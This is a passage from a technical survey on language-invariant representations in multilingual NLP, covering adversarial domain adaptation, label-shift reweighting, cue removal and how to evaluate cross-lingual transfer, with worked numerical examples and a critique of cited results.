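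Full invariance can also fail when language is a shortcut and the difference in label rates disappears after deployment. Suppose 20% of the English training reviews and 60% of the Swahili ones are positive, the encoder is invariant on this data, and the head makes no errors in English. The model then labels 20% of the Swahili reviews positive, so it finds at most a third of the positive ones. If half the reviews in each language are positive after deployment, it still misses at least two thirds of the positive Swahili reviews, which gives an error rate of at least 33% in Swahili.

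A better target is invariance within each label, where the representations of positive reviews have the same distribution in both languages, and so do those of negative reviews. Predictions then satisfy equalized odds, a fairness criterion that *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) describes as equal true positive and false positive rates. A perfect classifier meets this criterion whatever share of reviews is positive in each language.

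An imperfect classifier's positive predictions still aren't equally reliable in both languages. If it finds 90% of positives and wrongly flags 10% of negatives in each language, a "positive" prediction is correct 69% of the time in English and 93% in Swahili.

### The same limit in translation

Zhao, Hu and Risteski (2020), in *On Learning Language-Invariant Representations for Universal Machine Translation*, apply the argument to a model that translates from several languages. The "label" is now a whole sentence. Suppose the model translates French and Swahili into English. Let $T_F$ and $T_S$ be the distributions of English sentences in the two sets of training pairs, and let ε be the largest difference between the probabilities that French and Swahili give to any set of representations. For any decoder, the part of the model that writes the translation,

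$$e_{\text{French}} + e_{\text{Swahili}} \;\ge\; d_{TV}(T_F,T_S) - \varepsilon$$

where $d_{TV}$, the total variation distance, measures the difference between $T_F$ and $T_S$ in the same way that ε does for the representations. If the French data come from parliamentary debates and the Swahili data from sports news, the English sentences barely overlap and $d_{TV}$ is close to 1. With many source and target languages, at least one translation direction has an error rate of at least half the largest such distance, minus ε/2.

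The theorem assumes that each sentence has exactly one correct translation, so it counts a good paraphrase as an error, and a high error rate does not necessarily mean bad translations. The limit also comes from the difference in subject matter between the two datasets, so collecting similar text for each language would reduce it.

The proof also assumes that the decoder receives only the representation, so the limit does not apply to a decoder that has access to the original sentence. Attention gives a decoder access to individual token vectors, but this does not avoid the limit if the encoder has made those vectors invariant too.

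The paper also avoids the limit by assuming that sentences in every language are generated from one shared distribution of meanings, through an invertible map for each language. $T_F$ and $T_S$ are then identical, and the bound is zero. Under this assumption, the model can also learn to translate between two languages without parallel text (sentences paired with their translations) for that pair. Its error on the pair is at most a constant times the sum of the training errors along a chain of trained pairs connecting the two languages. Connecting 15 languages takes only 14 trained pairs out of a possible 105, but long chains weaken the guarantee.

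### Reweighting the labels

A developer can correct for unequal label rates by giving each English item a weight in the adversary's loss:

$$w_y = \frac{P_{\text{Swahili}}(y)}{P_{\text{English}}(y)}$$

In the review example, positive English reviews get a weight of 3 and negative ones 0.5. English is then also 60% positive in the adversary's weighted data, so the encoder can make the languages indistinguishable to the adversary without misclassifying any reviews. If every language has labelled data, as when language is a shortcut, the weights can be calculated from label counts. Sampling batches with the same share of each label in every language has the same effect.

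Without Swahili labels, the developer has to estimate the weights $w$. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes et al., 2020) estimates them from the classifier's predictions. Let $C_{ij}$ be the share of English items that the model assigns to class $i$ and that belong to class $j$, and let $\mu_i$ be the share of Swahili items it assigns to class $i$. If representations have the same distribution within each class in both languages, then $Cw = \mu$.

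Suppose the classifier finds 90% of positives and wrongly flags 10% of negatives in both languages. It calls 58% of Swahili reviews positive, and the equations are

$$0.18\,w_+ + 0.08\,w_- = 0.58, \qquad 0.02\,w_+ + 0.72\,w_- = 0.42$$

The solution is the correct weights, 3 and 0.5. But if the model correctly classifies only 50% of the positive Swahili reviews, it labels 34% of the reviews positive, and the estimated weight for positives is 1.5. That implies 30% of Swahili reviews are positive, half the true share. The estimate is therefore least reliable when zero-shot transfer works badly.

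Tachet des Combes and colleagues created 100 digit-image tasks with different label rates. Reweighting improved on ordinary gradient reversal in all of them, by an average of 6.6 points, and by more when the label rates differed more. On another digit task with unequal rates, gradient reversal got worse after a few epochs but the reweighted version did not, which supports the explanation that unequal rates cause the decline. However, they reported the best test accuracy reached at any point in training, and a developer without target labels could not tell when to stop to get that accuracy.

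*RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) tested 13 methods on 560 pairs of source and target data, including images, tables and English text. When label rates differed severely between source and target, nearly all the adaptation methods did worse than a model trained only on the source. Reweighted adversaries did better than ordinary ones but often still did worse than the source-only model. Choosing the stopping point from source data alone made results worse.

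A simpler correction helped more, often by 2 to 10 points. Garg and colleagues balanced the classes in the source data, and in the target data using the model's own predictions. After training, they adjusted the classifier's output to match the estimated target label rates. On text, a model trained only on source data did best overall with this final adjustment, so the adversary was unnecessary.

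None of these experiments used a multilingual model. The closest multilingual evidence comes from Artetxe and colleagues, who adjusted XLM-R's output thresholds. This improved results on XNLI, but the adjustment used the true proportion of each label.

### Mismatched classes

Equal label rates across languages do not guarantee that invariance matches each class with the same class in another language. In the toy hotel-review example, label rates were equal and the encoder was fully invariant, yet the model got every Swahili review wrong.

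The possible damage depends on the share of positive reviews in each language. If 20% of reviews are positive in both English and Swahili, the encoder can place every positive Swahili review among the English negatives and fill the English positive region with negative Swahili reviews. The error rate in Swahili is then 40%, the highest that invariance allows if the model makes no errors in English. If 20% of English reviews and 60% of Swahili reviews are positive, the error rate in Swahili can be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

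Aligning the domains can make a solvable problem unsolvable. Zhao and colleagues' 2019 domain adaptation paper gives an example in which source items are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and target items between 1 and 2. Source items above −0.5 and target items below 1.5 are positive, so a classifier that labels everything between −0.5 and 1.5 positive is right in both domains. Adding 1 to every source item and subtracting 1 from every target item aligns the domains perfectly, since both then cover the range from 0 to 1, but each point now has opposite labels in the two domains. Any classifier's error rates on the two domains then add up to 1, although the label-rate bound is zero.

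Source labels are not always enough to detect the mistake. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives an example in which the source fills the upper left and lower right quarters of a square and the target fills the other two. Points in the right half are labeled positive. In the source, these are also the points in the lower half, so an encoder can keep either the horizontal or the vertical coordinate and make no source errors. Both representations are also fully invariant. In the target, however, keeping the horizontal coordinate classifies every point correctly, while keeping the vertical one misclassifies every point.

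A multilingual encoder usually starts with some correct alignment from pre-training, so total mismatch is unlikely. But training against an adversary that distinguishes many languages can encourage the wrong alignment. *DAMP* (2022), which trains a multilingual parser for task-oriented dialogue, points out that an encoder can raise the adversary's loss by aligning Spanish "dormir" with French "dormir" without moving either closer to English "to sleep".

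The reward for doing this grows with the number of languages. Suppose 15 languages are equally common, English remains perfectly identifiable, and the other 14 are indistinguishable from one another. The best adversary's cross-entropy is then

$$\frac{14}{15}\ln 14 \approx 2.46$$

compared with $\ln 15 \approx 2.71$ when no language is identifiable. The encoder gets 91% of the maximum reward without aligning anything with English, the only language with labels. With 33 languages, as in Tanti and colleagues' experiments, it can get 96%.

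*DAMP* instead uses an adversary that only distinguishes English from other languages. That adversary's loss would be zero in this example, so the encoder could raise it only by making the other languages look more like English. Keung and colleagues avoided the problem by training a separate model for each target language. Neither design prevents mismatched classes within a pair of languages.

### Class-conditional adversaries and parallel text

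A class-conditional adversary compares positive English reviews with positive Swahili ones, and negative with negative. Given the true labels, it detects the mismatch in the hotel example, because favourable reviews are at +1 in English and −1 in Swahili. The encoder then has to align the classes correctly. This method requires task labels in both languages, which developers have when removing a language shortcut but not in zero-shot transfer.

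When target labels are unavailable, methods usually substitute the model's own predictions. The conditional domain adversarial network (CDAN) multiplies the representation by the predicted probability of each class and gives the adversary the results. In the hotel example, the predictions depend only on a representation that is already invariant, so the adversary's input is also invariant and the adversary cannot distinguish the domains. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that the label-rate bound of the 2019 paper also applies to CDAN, and to any number of classes.

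If the model's features have the same distribution in both languages within each class, the two languages' error rates add up to at most twice the highest error rate for any class in English. For a classifier that gets at most 5% of each English class wrong, the two error rates would add up to at most 10%. But developers cannot check whether the distributions match within each class without labels in the target language.

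*Crosslingual Transfer Learning for Relation and Event Extraction* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) uses class-wise alignment to find events, and relations between entities, in a new language. Nguyen and colleagues argue that an ordinary language adversary can align a target example with a source example of a different class. They instead learn two vectors for each class, one from each language, and use them for the alignment. This directly addresses the multilingual problem, though any method without target labels still has to infer each target example's class.

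Parallel text gives stronger evidence about which items belong together, because a review and its translation should have the same label. In the hotel example, each review is two units away from its translation, so a penalty on that distance would correct the mismatch. *XeroAlign* (Gritta and Iacobacci, 2021) tested this idea on XLM-R by translating the task data and training the model to give a sentence and its translation similar vectors. The paper reports state-of-the-art zero-shot results on three multilingual language-understanding tasks, and higher text-classification accuracy than XLM-R trained on labelled data.

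The method requires translating the task data into each target language, which can introduce new artefacts. Even so, it is the best tested of these repairs on a multilingual encoder.

### When the cue and the task are correlated

Removing a cue can also damage the task because the classifier used to find the cue relies partly on task features. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this can happen even when the cue's own features are enough to identify it perfectly.

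Suppose the representation consists of two numbers, a task feature $m$ and a cue feature $s$. The sign of $m$ gives the task label and the sign of $s$ gives the cue label. The last column shows the representation after one step of the projection method INLP.

| m | s | Share of items | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45% | (0, 0) |
| −1 | −1 | 45% | (0, 0) |
| −1 | 3 | 5% | (−2, 2) |
| 1 | −3 | 5% | (2, −2) |

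A probe that uses only $s$ predicts the cue perfectly, and the items nearest its boundary are 1 unit away. A probe that uses $m + s$ is also always right, but its nearest items are 1.41 units away. Many training methods produce the probe with the larger distance, called the margin, which here is the second probe.

INLP then deletes the direction $(1,1)$ that this probe uses. Nine tenths of the items end up at the same point regardless of their task label, so the task head can get only 55% of all items right. The cue can still be read perfectly from the remaining tenth. Deleting $s$ alone would have removed the cue feature and kept task accuracy at 100%.

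The theorem assumes a frozen representation with separate task and cue features, cue features from which a linear probe can predict the cue perfectly, and a probe trained to maximise its margin. It also requires the task features to predict the cue correctly for the items nearest the boundary of the probe that uses only cue features. Those are the items in the first two rows of the table.

A second theorem covers adversarial training when the encoder is frozen and only a linear layer above it can change. Take four equally common items with $(m, s)$ equal to $(1,1)$, $(-1,-1)$, $(3,-1)$ and $(-3,1)$, and let the layer output a single number. If it outputs $m$, the task margin is 1. If it outputs $(m+s)/\sqrt{2}$, every item sits at +1.41 or −1.41 according to its task label, and both cue values are equally common at each point. The adversary is right only half the time and the task margin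 is wider, so training favours this layer. But the model then depends on the cue, since changing $s$ from 1 to −1 in the first item moves its output from 1.41 to 0, which is on the decision boundary.

Kumar and colleagues tested the effect on four English datasets without imposing the theorem's assumptions. They varied how often the cue matched the label and measured each model's reliance on the cue with a spuriousness score:

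$$\psi(f) = \left|\,1 - \frac{\text{accuracy of } f \text{ where the correlation breaks}}{\text{accuracy of a clean classifier on the same items}}\,\right|$$

The clean classifier is trained only on items with one value of the cue, so the cue cannot help it. If the clean classifier gets 80% of these items right and the tested model 60%, the score is 0.25. The score uses an absolute value, so a model that does better than the clean one also gets a positive score. A developer also needs the two accuracies to tell which model did better.

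| Dataset | Task | Cue | Score with an adversary, compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Contradiction or not | Negation words | Lower, but well above zero |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Whether a tweet mentions a user | Author's gender | No significant reduction |
| Twitter-AAE | Sentiment | Author's race | No significant reduction |
| Synthetic-Text | Whether a sentence contains a number word | Sentence length | Higher (ordinary training scored zero) |

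The researchers chose the adversary's strength to remove as much of the cue as possible. On MultiNLI, they also started from a clean classifier, and adversarial training made it rely on the cue.

INLP did more damage, eventually reducing the MultiNLI accuracy of clean classifiers to random guessing whenever the cue and the label were correlated. Stopping early did not solve the problem. On the synthetic data with an 80% match, changing the sentence length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 points when task accuracy began to fall, which was a larger shift than before removal.

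The same problem can arise with language. If the adversary is trained on English news and Swahili sports text, it can use topic to identify the language, so the encoder learns to hide topic as well. This is another reason to give the adversary similar text in every language.

### Overlap in newer models

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, measured how closely cue and task directions overlap in two small text-generating models, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B. He trained one linear probe for the task and another for the cue, then took the absolute cosine similarity of their weight vectors:

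$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|w_{\text{task}}^\top w_{\text{cue}}|}{\lVert w_{\text{task}}\rVert\,\lVert w_{\text{cue}}\rVert}$$

Perpendicular directions have an overlap of zero, and two random directions in Llama's 2,048 dimensions would have one of about 0.02.

Two of the cues were artificially added to English film reviews. One put negative reviews in capitals and positive ones in lower case, and the other added one speaker's name to negative reviews and another's to positive ones. The third cue was word overlap between premise and hypothesis in MultiNLI. The table shows accuracy on data where the cue did not help, after training on data where 99% of the items had the cue. The penalty discourages overlap between the two directions during fine-tuning.

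| Cue | Model | Ordinary training | With overlap penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama | 69.6 | 79.6 |
| Capitals | Gemma | 61.2 | 71.2 |
| Speaker name | Llama | 86.0 | 85.8 |
| Speaker name | Gemma | 88.2 | 88.0 |
| Word overlap | Llama | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Word overlap | Gemma | 81.3 | 91.3 |

After ordinary training, the overlap between the cue's direction and the task's was 0.28 in Llama and 0.23 in Gemma when the cue was capitals. When the cue was speaker names, the overlap was below 0.01 in both models, although probes could identify the speaker almost perfectly. Singh concludes that a cue does the most harm when its direction overlaps with the task's, and that the penalty helps only in those cases.

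The idea is plausible, but these results need independent replication. All four gains are exactly 10.0 points, which is very unlikely across two models and two tasks. The appendix also plots an overlap of roughly 0.1 for speaker names during training, about the same as for word overlap in MultiNLI, where the penalty supposedly helped. The plots of repeated runs are labeled "illustrative", so it is unclear whether they show real measurements.

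### Data where the cue and the label disagree

The most direct way to fix a correlated cue is to add items that break the correlation. In the two-feature table, adding items at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ would give the probe that reads only $s$ the widest margin. INLP would then delete the cue feature and leave the task feature intact.

Finding such items automatically can be difficult. Singh tried training a model once, then retraining it with extra weight on the items it got wrong. On the reviews with capitals, Llama got only 7 of 10,000 training items wrong, so there were almost none to give extra weight.

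Kumar and colleagues suggest counterfactual data, in which people or hand-written rules change the cue in an existing item and keep everything else the same. The developer then trains the model to give the original and edited versions the same representation. How well this works depends on the edits, which have to cover the different forms the cue takes.

When the cue is language, a translation is an approximate counterfactual because it changes the language and keeps most of the meaning. Translated task data, which Gritta and Iacobacci used to align XLM-R, can therefore also break a correlation between language and label if the developer translates items with every label in both directions. Their experiments tested zero-shot transfer, but not whether the method removes a language shortcut.

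## Transfer to new languages, language pairs and tasks

Developers who remove a cue usually hope the model will then work better in other settings. Papers call such an improvement "transfer", but they use the word for four different claims.

In seen-language transfer, the model improves on a language that has no task labels but whose unlabelled text was used to train the adversary. In unseen-language transfer, the model improves on a language that neither the task head nor the adversary trained on, though the encoder may have been pre-trained on it. In new-pair transfer, a quality estimation or translation model improves on a combination of languages that it did not train on. In new-task transfer, the model improves on another dataset or a different task.

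Evidence that gradient reversal transfers to new languages, new language pairs or new tasks is weak evidence for the other two kinds of transfer. Suppose an encoder places English texts around the point (0, 0), German texts around (1, 0) and Swahili texts around (0, 1). An adversary that compares English with German can make the encoder drop the first coordinate. English and German then coincide, but Swahili is as far from English as before. The error bound behind gradient reversal covers only the two domains that the adversary compared, so it doesn't limit the error on Swahili.

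A quality estimation model trained on Romanian–English might ignore the source sentence and use only the English translation. It could still do well on Nepali–English, where the translations are also in English, so a demanding test of transfer to a new pair has to change the language of the translation too.

Most experiments with language adversaries test transfer to languages seen in training. *Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer Learning with Multiple Source and Target Languages* (2024) extends this set-up to information extraction with several source and target languages, using unlabelled text in all of them. Its adversary in effect compares all the source languages as one group with all the target languages as another, so languages within each group can still differ from one another.

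| Study | What the adversary predicts | Seen language | Unseen language | New pair | New dataset or task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Language | Chinese, Arabic | – | – | – |
| Adel and colleagues | Language | French | – | – | – |
| Keung and colleagues | Language | German, Chinese and others | – | – | – |
| Tanti and colleagues | Language | Up to 33 languages | – | – | – |
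| *Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer Learning with Multiple Source and Target Languages* | Language | Several at once | – | – | – |
| Belinkov and colleagues | Label, from the hypothesis | – | – | – | Twelve English inference sets |
| Stacey and colleagues | Label, from the hypothesis | – | – | – | The same twelve sets |
| Behnke and colleagues | Score, from the translation | – | – | – | – |

A dash means that these experiments did not include the test, though someone may have run it elsewhere. The last row is empty because Behnke and colleagues tried a new language pair only with their shuffled-pair model. The work on multiword expressions and on Romanian and Italian reviews would add two more empty rows, since every test language had labelled training data.

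The columns for unseen languages and new pairs are empty, so the case for using an adversary there has to rest on indirect evidence.

### Detectable language and transfer

If language information hinders transfer, a model should transfer better between languages it separates less. *Discriminating Form and Meaning in Multilingual Models with Minimal-Pair ABX Tasks* (de Seyssel, Chi and colleagues, 2025) examines this in a retrained copy of the smaller XLM-R, using a measure of language information that needs no probe.

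Each test compares three sentences. For example, X and A are English sentences with different meanings, and B is the German translation of A. If the vector of X is closer to that of A than to that of B, the model has grouped the sentences by language. Meaning can't explain the difference, because A and B mean the same. The language score of a language pair is the share of about 100,000 such triplets in which X is closer to A, and 0.5 is chance. For the meaning score, A is the German translation of X, and B is a German sentence with a different meaning.

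de Seyssel and colleagues scored 630 pairs drawn from 36 languages. They then trained classifiers in one language, tested them in another, and fitted

$$\text{accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,(\text{language score}) + \beta_2\,(\text{meaning score})$$

| Task | Languages | Language coefficient | Meaning coefficient | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 18 | −1.66 (p < 0.001) | −0.07 (not significant) | 32% |
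| Named-entity recognition | 18 | −0.51 (p < 0.001) | +0.06 (not significant) | 15% |
| Natural language inference | 13 | −0.10 (not significant) | −0.015 (not significant) | 30% |

If accuracy is measured from 0 to 1, a language score 0.1 higher is associated with a drop of about 17 points in tagging and 5 in entity recognition.

These numbers compare language pairs within one model from which no information was removed, so they do not show what removal would do. English and Japanese may be easy to tell apart and also transfer badly because their word order and script differ, and adversarial training cannot change those differences.

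The study's results within single languages strengthen this doubt. When de Seyssel and colleagues trained and tested a tagger in the same language, so that no transfer between languages was involved, it was again less accurate on the languages that stood out most from the others (coefficient −1.78). They suggest that the model failed to encode the grammar these languages share with others. If so, the problem arose in pre-training, and hiding the language during fine-tuning would not fix it.

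The p-values are also too small if the regression treated language pairs as independent. Eighteen languages give 306 ordered pairs, but each language appears in 34 of them, so one unusual language can shift many data points.

The result for inference is hard to interpret because the two scores together explain almost as much of the variance as they do in tagging, yet neither coefficient is significant. This can happen when two predictors are closely correlated, as these are (r = −0.72 over all pairs), or when there are few data points. The lack of significance therefore does not establish that language information is harmless in inference.

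### Better alignment without better transfer

An experiment that changes the encoder is more informative than a correlation. In *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026) trained the smaller XLM-R on translated sentence pairs before fine-tuning it. They used 80,000 to 100,000 sentence pairs each for German–English, English–Kazakh, Japanese–Kazakh and Korean–Kazakh.

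One study trained 28 models, using each of the seven possible combinations of three losses on each of four language pairs. The sentence-level loss pulls the representations of translations together and pushes those of other sentences apart. The token-level loss does something similar with words, and the third loss continues the usual prediction of hidden words. The study then fine-tuned each model on English and tested it in nine other languages, five of which were in none of the four pairs.

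| Task | Part trained on English | Accuracy without alignment | Change across the 28 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | Whole model | 0.72 | −0.03 to +0.04 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | Task head only | 0.63 | −0.09 to +0.10 |
| Topic classification | Whole model | 0.88 | −0.04 to +0.01 |
| Topic classification | Task head only | 0.72 | −0.20 to +0.15 |

Alignment helped most in topic classification with a frozen encoder, where every model trained with the sentence-level loss gained 10 to 15 points. The best of these models reached 0.87, while fine-tuning the whole model without alignment reached 0.88, so alignment mostly duplicated the benefit of fine-tuning.

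Veitsman and colleagues explain the weak results by comparing gradients. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the alignment loss and $g_t$ that of the task loss. A small step of size μ that lowers the alignment loss changes the task loss by about

$$\Delta L_t \approx -\mu\; g_a^\top g_t$$

The step helps both objectives when their gradients point in similar directions, but makes the task worse when the dot product of the gradients is negative. In topic classification the gradients mostly pointed in similar directions, whereas in tagging they were often nearly perpendicular and sometimes opposed.

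This account fits the frozen encoder better than full fine-tuning. When the whole model was trained, tagging usually gained a point or two even though the gradients agreed poorly, while topic classification gained almost nothing even though they agreed well. Perpendicular gradients also do not conflict. Two random directions in a space of 270 million parameters are almost exactly perpendicular, so agreement near zero may only mean that the two objectives are largely unrelated.

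None of the 28 models used an adversary, but their sentence-level loss directly encourages language neutrality. If training for neutrality does not reliably improve transfer, there is less reason to expect that training for language confusion, a weaker property, will improve it.

### Better transfer with more separable languages

Gradients can also conflict between languages, when a step that improves Korean makes Swahili worse. Hoang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution*, treated each language as a separate objective and corrected such conflicts within blocks of parameters. One of their three correction rules, PCGrad, removes the conflicting part of a gradient:

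$$g_i \leftarrow g_i - \frac{g_i^\top g_j}{\lVert g_j\rVert^2}\,g_j \qquad \text{if } g_i^\top g_j < 0$$

If two languages have the gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 1), the plain average is (0, 0.5), and a step along it does not lower the first language's loss. After correction, the gradients become (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.25, 0.75), and a step along it lowers both losses.

Hoang and colleagues fine-tuned four text-generating models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 1,630 examples in each of eight languages. They then tested the models on reading comprehension, science, mathematics and general knowledge in German, Spanish, French, Japanese and Portuguese, none of which appeared in the fine-tuning data. The table gives average scores in these five languages. The balanced baseline draws equally on every training language but does not correct conflicts.

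| Model | Before fine-tuning | Balanced baseline | Three correction rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.3 | 51.3 | 52.4–52.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.1 | 52.6 | 54.1–54.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 71.2 | 68.1 | 70.0–70.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 74.4 | 73.4 | 74.3–74.8 |

All the rules beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 2.7 points. This is a real improvement in unseen languages for the Llama models, but ordinary fine-tuning had made the Qwen models worse, and most of their gain comes from correction returning them to roughly where they started.

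Languages became easier to separate in the early and late layers of the same models. Hoang and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score, which compares a text's distance from others in its own language with its distance from the nearest other language. The score was higher in those layers than after ordinary fine-tuning, and it stayed near zero in the middle layers. They treat the increase as associated with better transfer, not as its cause. They measured it on the eight training languages and not on the five where transfer improved.

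Even so, the result is a counterexample to the idea that better transfer requires making language harder to detect in a model's representations. A model that generates text needs language information near its output to produce the right language. The middle layers must also contain this information, because the languages separate again in later layers, which can compute that separation only from what the middle layers pass on. A silhouette score near zero in the middle layers shows only that language has little effect on distances between representations, and a newly trained probe might still identify the language easily.

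### Inference models on other tasks

The hypothesis-only adversaries brought small gains on other inference datasets, but transfer to a different task is a harder test. Ravuru and Srivastava applied eight methods for reducing shortcuts to BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MultiNLI, then used the models without further training to classify English film reviews and news topics. An inference model can classify a text by scoring each class as a hypothesis, such as "This article is about sport", and choosing the one that the text most probably entails.

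The eight methods do not include gradient reversal. One trains the model a second time with extra weight on the items it got wrong the first time. Another, a product of experts, combines the model with a simple classifier that sees only the cues, so that learning them helps the main model less. Others retrain on groups balanced for each cue, and one is the linear erasure method LEACE.

Both untreated models scored 81.2% on sentiment, and the changes ranged from −3.6 to +3.0 points. The changes were larger on topics. The next table compares the topic results with those on HANS, an inference test in which relying on word overlap leads to many wrong answers. All figures are changes in percentage points from ordinary training.

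| Method | BERT, HANS | BERT, topics | RoBERTa, HANS | RoBERTa, topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra weight on first errors | +5.8 | −12.6 | −2.0 | +9.0 |
| Product of experts with group weights | +12.6 | −5.8 | +4.1 | −1.9 |
| Fine-tuning on balanced groups | +4.4 | −6.9 | +2.3 | +0.7 |
| LEACE | +4.9 | −1.2 | −2.9 | +4.1 |

With the same method, RoBERTa gained 9.0 points and BERT lost 12.6, averaged over three seeds, but the evidence for the gain is stronger. RoBERTa's scores varied little between seeds, and its gain is about six times its standard error. BERT's scores had a standard deviation of 15.8 points, and its loss is only 1.3 times its standard error. That loss could be chance, as could BERT's losses of 6 to 7 points with other methods.

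The direction of the changes is more interesting than their size. Ravuru and Srivastava report both HANS and topic accuracy for six of the methods, and the two moved in opposite directions in 11 of the 12 combinations of method and encoder. The combinations share the same two baselines, so this is weaker evidence than 11 independent results, but it fits their suggestion that shortcuts learned from inference data can be useful in other tasks. For example, word overlap is a reasonable cue for topic even though it is misleading for entailment, since an article about sport often contains the word "sport".

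A gain or drop on a new task therefore does not prove that removal worked or failed. For example, RoBERTa's largest gain on topics came from a treatment that made it slightly worse on the shortcut test.

### Changes of genre

Developers also use domain adversaries within one language, for example to adapt a classifier from news to social media. Garg and colleagues got better results on English text without an adversary.

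Mixtures of experts, which combine the predictions of several models, can use genre information instead of hiding it. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (Wright, 2022) considers them alongside domain-adversarial training in a chapter on transformers with several source domains. A domain classifier can set the weight of each expert, using the same information that an adversary would remove. Mixtures of experts are therefore a useful comparison wherever genres differ in ways that matter for the label.

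### An evaluation protocol

A convincing test of gradient reversal for transfer needs five things.

1. **Languages held out from both heads.** The developer should divide the languages into those with task labels, those that only the adversary sees, and those that neither head sees, and report the last two groups separately. If only the adversary's languages improve, the encoder has adapted to them in particular. Some languages are harder than others, so a second run should swap the two groups. Held-out languages should also vary in family and script. For quality estimation, the held-out pairs should include a new translation language.

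2. **Model selection without target labels.** Instead of relying on English accuracy alone, the developer can set aside a few labelled languages for validation, choose λ and the stopping point by their average score, and never report them as test results. If the developer does have some target labels, training on them is another baseline to beat.

3. **Several seeds.** If scores have a standard deviation of $s$ between seeds and each method gets $n$ independent runs, the difference between two averages has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. For a gain of $d$ to equal two standard errors, the developer needs

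$$n = \frac{8s^2}{d^2}$$

Detecting a gain of 2 points takes two runs per method when $s$ is 1 point, but 50 when $s$ is 5, which is about the spread of the untreated BERT model on topics. Two runs should be a minimum, since so few give only a rough estimate of $s$.

4. **A tuned baseline without an adversary.** The baseline should get as many trials as the adversarial model and the same range of encoder learning rates. Centring belongs in the comparison when the cue is language. A run with shuffled language labels is also useful, because its adversary has nothing to learn. If that run helps as much, the benefit comes from noise in training and not from hiding the language. For a model that already does the task before fine-tuning, its original score should be in the table too, as the Qwen results show.

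5. **Results per language.** An average can rise while some languages lose. With one of the correction rules, Llama 3's average over the five unseen languages rose by 1.5 points, but Spanish gained 3.2 and Japanese lost 0.2. Across both Llama models and all three rules, Japanese changed by between −1.1 and +0.8 points, while the four European languages improved in nearly every comparison. Italian and English were among the training languages, so the European languages had close relatives there and Japanese did not. A developer who needs the model for Japanese would learn little from the average.
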